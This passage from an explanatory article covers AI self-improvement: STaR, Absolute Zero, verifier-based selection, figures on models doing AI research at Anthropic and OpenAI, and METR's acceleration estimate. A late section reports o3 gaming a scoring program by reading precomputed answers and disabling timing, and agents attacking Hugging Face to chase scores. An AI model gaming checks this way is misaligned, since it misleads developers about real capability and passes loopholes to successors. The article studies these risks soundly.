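| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
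| STaR | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On the everyday questions, GPT-J trained with STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. The STaR model learned from the same questions and answers as the model fine-tuned on answers alone, so its advantage came from reasoning that GPT-J had written itself, starting from only a few human examples.

Checking only the final answer lets some bad reasoning through. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of questions with five options each and guesses at random on the rest. It will guess right on another 14%, so almost a third of the reasoning that passes the check ends in a lucky guess.

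Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues described in 2025, also removed the human-written questions. A single model generates programming tasks and tries to solve them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that each task is valid and that the solution is correct. The model's reward for generating a task is higher the less often it solves the task, but zero if it never does. This encourages the model to generate hard tasks that it can still sometimes solve.

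Training began with one program that returns its input. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code, gained an average of 5 percentage points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests, without practising any mathematics problems. People still supplied the base model, the three kinds of task and the interpreter used to check correctness.

The improvement in mathematics may partly reflect ability the model already had. Absolute Zero raised the average score of Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from another family, by only about 3 points. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical Qwen model with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did not help models from other families. So a large gain in a Qwen model is weak evidence that it learned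 something new from the checks.

Without any outside check, models usually stop improving early. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models criticised and revised their own answers. Improvement levelled off after a few revisions, and models that revised their reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, depends on external benchmarks to decide which changes to keep.

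### Why imitating oneself is not an improvement step

The 2026 version of Zenil's paper explains what is missing from a loop without selection. If Q is the successor and Qₜ is the model whose output it trains on, its expected cross-entropy loss is:

loss = H(Qₜ) + D(Qₜ ‖ Q)

When a new model Q is trained on the output of an old model Qₜ, its expected loss is H + D. H is the entropy of the old model's output, which training Q can't change. D measures how far Q differs from Qₜ and is 0 only when they are the same, so perfect training reproduces the old model. With a finite sample, the new model drifts from the old one, but the loss doesn't favor drift towards truth or greater skill.

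Filtering changes what the successor has to match. If w(x) is the share of outputs x that the verifier accepts, the new target is:

Q_w(x) = w(x) · Qₜ(x) / Z

In the filtering example, w is 0.8 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, and the rescaling factor Z is 0.31. The successor still trains by predicting the next token, but it improves because of w, which the loss function doesn't determine.

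An earlier version of the paper argued that a system must collapse as it becomes independent of outside data, and that generative AI can only analyse and recombine what is in its training text. The current version drops both claims. It acknowledges that a highly autonomous system could keep gathering evidence from the world, and that a neural network may produce a novel proposition. The calculation for accumulated data also shows that outside data can shrink to a tiny share of the total without causing collapse.

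The paper's criterion is now whether a proposed change faces a test whose result isn't determined by the model's current beliefs. Many tests qualify, including a trusted speed test for code, a sound proof checker, a physical measurement and the rules of a game. New human text can help but isn't required. A model's agreement with itself doesn't qualify, and neither does a judge trained to agree with the model it judges.

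*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" more broadly, for any repeated, automated process that works without continuous human supervision, even one with external verifiers or teacher models. By that definition, Absolute Zero improves itself. By Zenil's reasoning, it can do so because the Python interpreter corrects it. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither supports premise 5 for a model with an interpreter.

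The researchers tested the argument with the same 48 hidden rules. A program started with eight digits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them, and added one more digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. The source of that digit differed.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 88% |
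| The true sequence, where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program's chosen rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so a system can agree perfectly with its own evidence while learning nothing about the world. Querying the positions where the program was least certain identified a rule after about five rounds on average, compared with about seven for random positions.

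The experiment is less informative about language models because it uses short programs, and its outside source supplies true data instead of judging the program's proposals. It therefore shows the value of new observations more directly than the value of a verifier. It also doesn't test sharpening, where a model improves by making better use of what it already contains.

A model used as a judge may share the errors of other models in its family. The researchers compared how 26 versions of open models predicted simple sequences of digits. The part of the predictions that no mixture of the candidate rules could explain had an average correlation of 0.47 between models in the same family and 0.29 between models in different families. They chose this comparison after another had shown no family effect, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, a developer choosing a model to judge training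 data would do better to pick one from a different family than the model being trained, though the two would still share some errors.

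## Using models to improve later models

A developer can train a new model on an older model's text, but this helps only if something selects the better text. The developer can also have the older model do AI research by writing code, running experiments, building training tasks and helping design its successor.

Suppose a model suggests a change to a training recipe. It trains one small network with the change and one without, then tests both on text that neither has seen. The old recipe gives a loss of 2.90 and the new one 2.87, so the model keeps the change. The model's beliefs didn't determine this result, so the experiment meets Zenil's criterion for a useful test, and premise 5 doesn't rule out learning from it. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between data that a model generates from its own parameters and data that it gets by trial and error in an environment.

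AI research can produce models that are better at AI research. Zhang and colleagues use computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and eventually slows down, and the strong kind, which also raises the system's ability to improve itself. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

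### How much of the research models do

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. An Anthropic securities filing put the share above 90% for September. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

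Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its AI performs. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, a model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and no area reached AL5. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

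Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that AI systems help evaluate work that AI did. The index also measures a share of the work, which may differ from a share of the progress. If people still make the few decisions that everything else depends on, a model could lead a quarter of the work but contribute much less than a quarter of the improvement.

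OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks by themselves. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. Two more figures in the table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

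| Kind of task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The 29% matters most for self-improvement, because a successor that learns by reinforcement needs new environments to learn in.

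People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training and safety researchers named only ideas that came from people.

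Models have already run a whole research project after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the result was no better than the weak model alone, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings with one another and reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

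### Estimates of the speed-up

None of these figures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks, tried to estimate this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence and estimated the overall acceleration at about 2 times, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

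METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the effects of the different causes add together, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, treated METR's estimate as important new evidence. Its forecasts had hardly changed in its previous update, but in November it concluded that AI able to fully automate AI research would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that this could happen, but puts the probability somewhat below 50%.

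Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but it is hard to say by how much.

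The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including unreleased models makes that argument harder to defend. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

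OpenAI found a much smaller effect. On its version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the two periods overlap, the comparison would understate any recent acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) nevertheless describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's published evidence and says it supports people who doubt that AI research will accelerate uncontrollably.

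The largest estimates of productivity gains come from staff surveys, which are the weakest evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed an Anthropic survey and objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, noting that people answer such questions inaccurately. In METR's own 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

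The eightfold increase in code is hard to convert into an estimate of research progress for another reason. A reader of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR described the extreme case, in which coding takes half of a researcher's time and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, so an eightfold increase means that some part of this description is wrong. Perhaps AI also sped up the other work, or perhaps engineers now write a lot of code they would previously have thought not worth the effort.

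### Where a closed loop would stall

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asked what a system would need in order to keep improving with no information from outside. Someone outside the system judges its performance, but the judgment can't reach the system, which has to rely on an internal substitute such as a reward. Schaul, who works at Google DeepMind, named three conditions:

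1. **Feedback:** The internal reward must be informative and must stay aligned with what the outside judge wants.
2. **Coverage:** The system must keep generating experience that is varied enough to include whatever the judge cares about.
3. **Scale:** The system must have enough capacity, computing power and time.

He argued that a closed system can go vastly beyond its initial data if all three conditions hold. He therefore rejected premise 5 in principle, but added that nobody had yet established a method for meeting the first two conditions with language in general.

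Schaul's example comes from mathematics. An agent has a proof checker and a list of theorems and conjectures, and earns one point for each new proof of a statement on the list. It can also invent lemmas, which are intermediate results, and save them for later use. The outside judge wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Feedback is almost no problem, because the checker rejects false proofs and the agent earns nothing for proving trivial statements of its own. Coverage is harder, because there are endless true lemmas and the agent has to invent those that lead towards the hypothesis, which the checker can't identify. When Claude helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, Levent Alpöge chose the direction, so a person supplied some of what Schaul's agent would have to find by itself.

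In medicine, a closed loop would stall much earlier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidate drugs slow dementia, and a trial takes five years. To avoid the wait, a system might rely on a blood test that 90% of the effective drugs pass, along with 1% of the ineffective ones. About 9 effective and 100 ineffective drugs pass, so the share of effective drugs rises from 0.1% to about 8%. Repeating the same test adds nothing, and a system that designs new drugs to pass it may produce ones that change the blood marker without affecting the disease. Only trials can correct this, and faster computation doesn't shorten them.

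Some questions have no agreed answer even after years, such as whether a historical interpretation is fair. Answers can be judged by people's preferences, but then the system isn't closed because it depends on people. A reward model can run without people, but Schaul considers it exploitable, especially on outputs unlike those it learned from. He proposes many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, that each have a reliable score, and a critic that decides which games are worth playing. The difficulty then lies in the critic's choice of games, because the more persuasive side may win a debate even if it is wrong.

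Some AI research gives quick results that are hard to dispute. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small network, with fixed tests of correctness. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But it may take months to find out whether a new training method will make a full-sized model more useful or safer, and the supervision project shows that success on a small, scored version isn't enough to tell.

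### Skills that carry over and rewards that mislead

The loop could still work in fields without exact checks if skills learned from verifiable rewards carried over to those fields. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their performance in other areas, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. But the tests in other areas also had known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether skills transfer to matters of judgment.

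Anthropic tested models' research judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these figures don't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The increase is better evidence that models' judgment is improving, provided that the judge doesn't simply favour suggestions by newer versions of itself.

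In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do because their designers choose tasks that a program can mark. He uses data from OpenAI and Google to show that models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. However, how easily a task can be checked can't explain all of the unevenness, because code for running models is fairly easy to test and had the lowest success rate in OpenAI's table.

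Even when answers can be checked, the reward may differ from what the developer wants. In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster version of a program. The model instead wrote code that found the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing. It exploited the scoring in about 30% of attempts at a set of AI research tasks where it could read the scoring code, and in under 1% of attempts at another set of software tasks. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent example of models optimizing for a good score over what their designers wanted. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its reinforcement learning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

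These flaws matter more when models build the training tasks. If one model leaves a loophole in a task, reinforcement learning will teach its successor to use the loophole, and the successor may then write the next set of tasks. As Schaul points out, reinforcement learning can't correct the feedback it uses to correct a system's behaviour. Someone has to compare the score with the intended result, at least occasionally.

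### Learning during use

Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release. A deployed model can still learn something from a conversation, because the text it is currently processing, called its context, influences what it writes next. This effect ends when the text leaves the context. Software can extend it by saving notes for later prompts, as AlphaEvolve saves programs. In Schaul's terms, the parameters are now fixed and the context is transient, so only the saved notes carry over.

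A note works well for a fact, such as a customer's address, but less well for a skill that is hard to put into words. Dwarkesh Patel has compared relying on notes for such skills to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then giving written advice to the next student, who has never played.

Sutton considers this the more basic limit on language models. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, so it has to learn the details of its job and the people it works with as it works, as animals do. He thinks an agent that could do this would need no separate training phase. Silver and Sutton likewise want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of many short, unconnected conversations.

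Updating a model's parameters during use is difficult because new learning tends to overwrite old. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers changed only a small set of memory parameters especially relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned just as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. A company would also have to worry about what users might teach its model, and keep repeating its safety tests.

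In 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduced forgetting by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an expert's demonstration in its context, and the student attempts the task without it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on text the student wrote, which turns a temporary effect of the context into a lasting change in the parameters. The method taught new skills better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting, and one model could learn several skills in succession. Zhang and colleagues review other approaches from 2026, including SkillRL, which builds a library of reusable skills, and GENOME, which varies and selects small sets of added parameters. They still consider the changes that current systems make to themselves superficial.

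Companies can partly make up for a model's fixed parameters by training new models often. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a company trains each model on records of its predecessors' work, as the AliceAI developers did with agent records, lessons from use can reach the new model's parameters within months. This is much slower than a person learning on the job, but every copy of the new model then has those lessons.

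### Whether progress will speed up or slow down

Better models speed up research, but further improvements may be harder to find. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to double the capability of its models by some measure, and each doubling makes its research twice as fast. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than 7. Any number of doublings would then fit into four years, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped the acceleration. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the work.

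METR's estimate is the best evidence for acceleration because it measures the models that research produced instead of the amount of code or the opinions of staff. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic adds that the length of task models can complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. It argues that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that models do well.

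The history of computer chips is good evidence that improvements become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. AI could add researchers much faster than universities can train them, so this evidence suggests that each improvement will take more work, but not that progress must slow down.

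Work that AI can't speed up also sets a limit. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − a + a/s) times as fast:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI speeds up only half of the work, making that half 100 times as fast instead of 10 times adds little to the overall speed. Automating more kinds of work helps much more. Anthropic expects human code review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it, and it already uses Claude to check proposed changes. It estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

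Experiments need computing power and time as well as ideas. If a team spends 10 days designing a training run that takes 30, instant design would shorten the cycle only from 40 days to 30. Models can ease this limit by making training code more efficient or by learning more from small experiments, but a large run still takes time. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answers were 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power, which suggests that they find computing power scarcer than colleagues. The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's report describes a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power is the only remaining limit on the pace.

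Anthropic also describes a scenario it considers unlikely, in which the trend stalls. More data and computing power might not produce the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, and progress would then have to wait for a new idea. Chips and electricity could also run short. Mother Jones points out that recent gains came with huge increases in spending, which may not continue.

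OpenAI has published the cross-entropy loss of its base models over time, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but the loss then fell substantially by GPT-6.2. On this evidence, OpenAI's models improved from 2023 to late 2025 mainly through post-training and reasoning, with little improvement in predicting text. Toby Ord suspects that the lack of improvement in loss is partly an artefact of measurement, because losses are hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, and OpenAI tested on a small amount of text.
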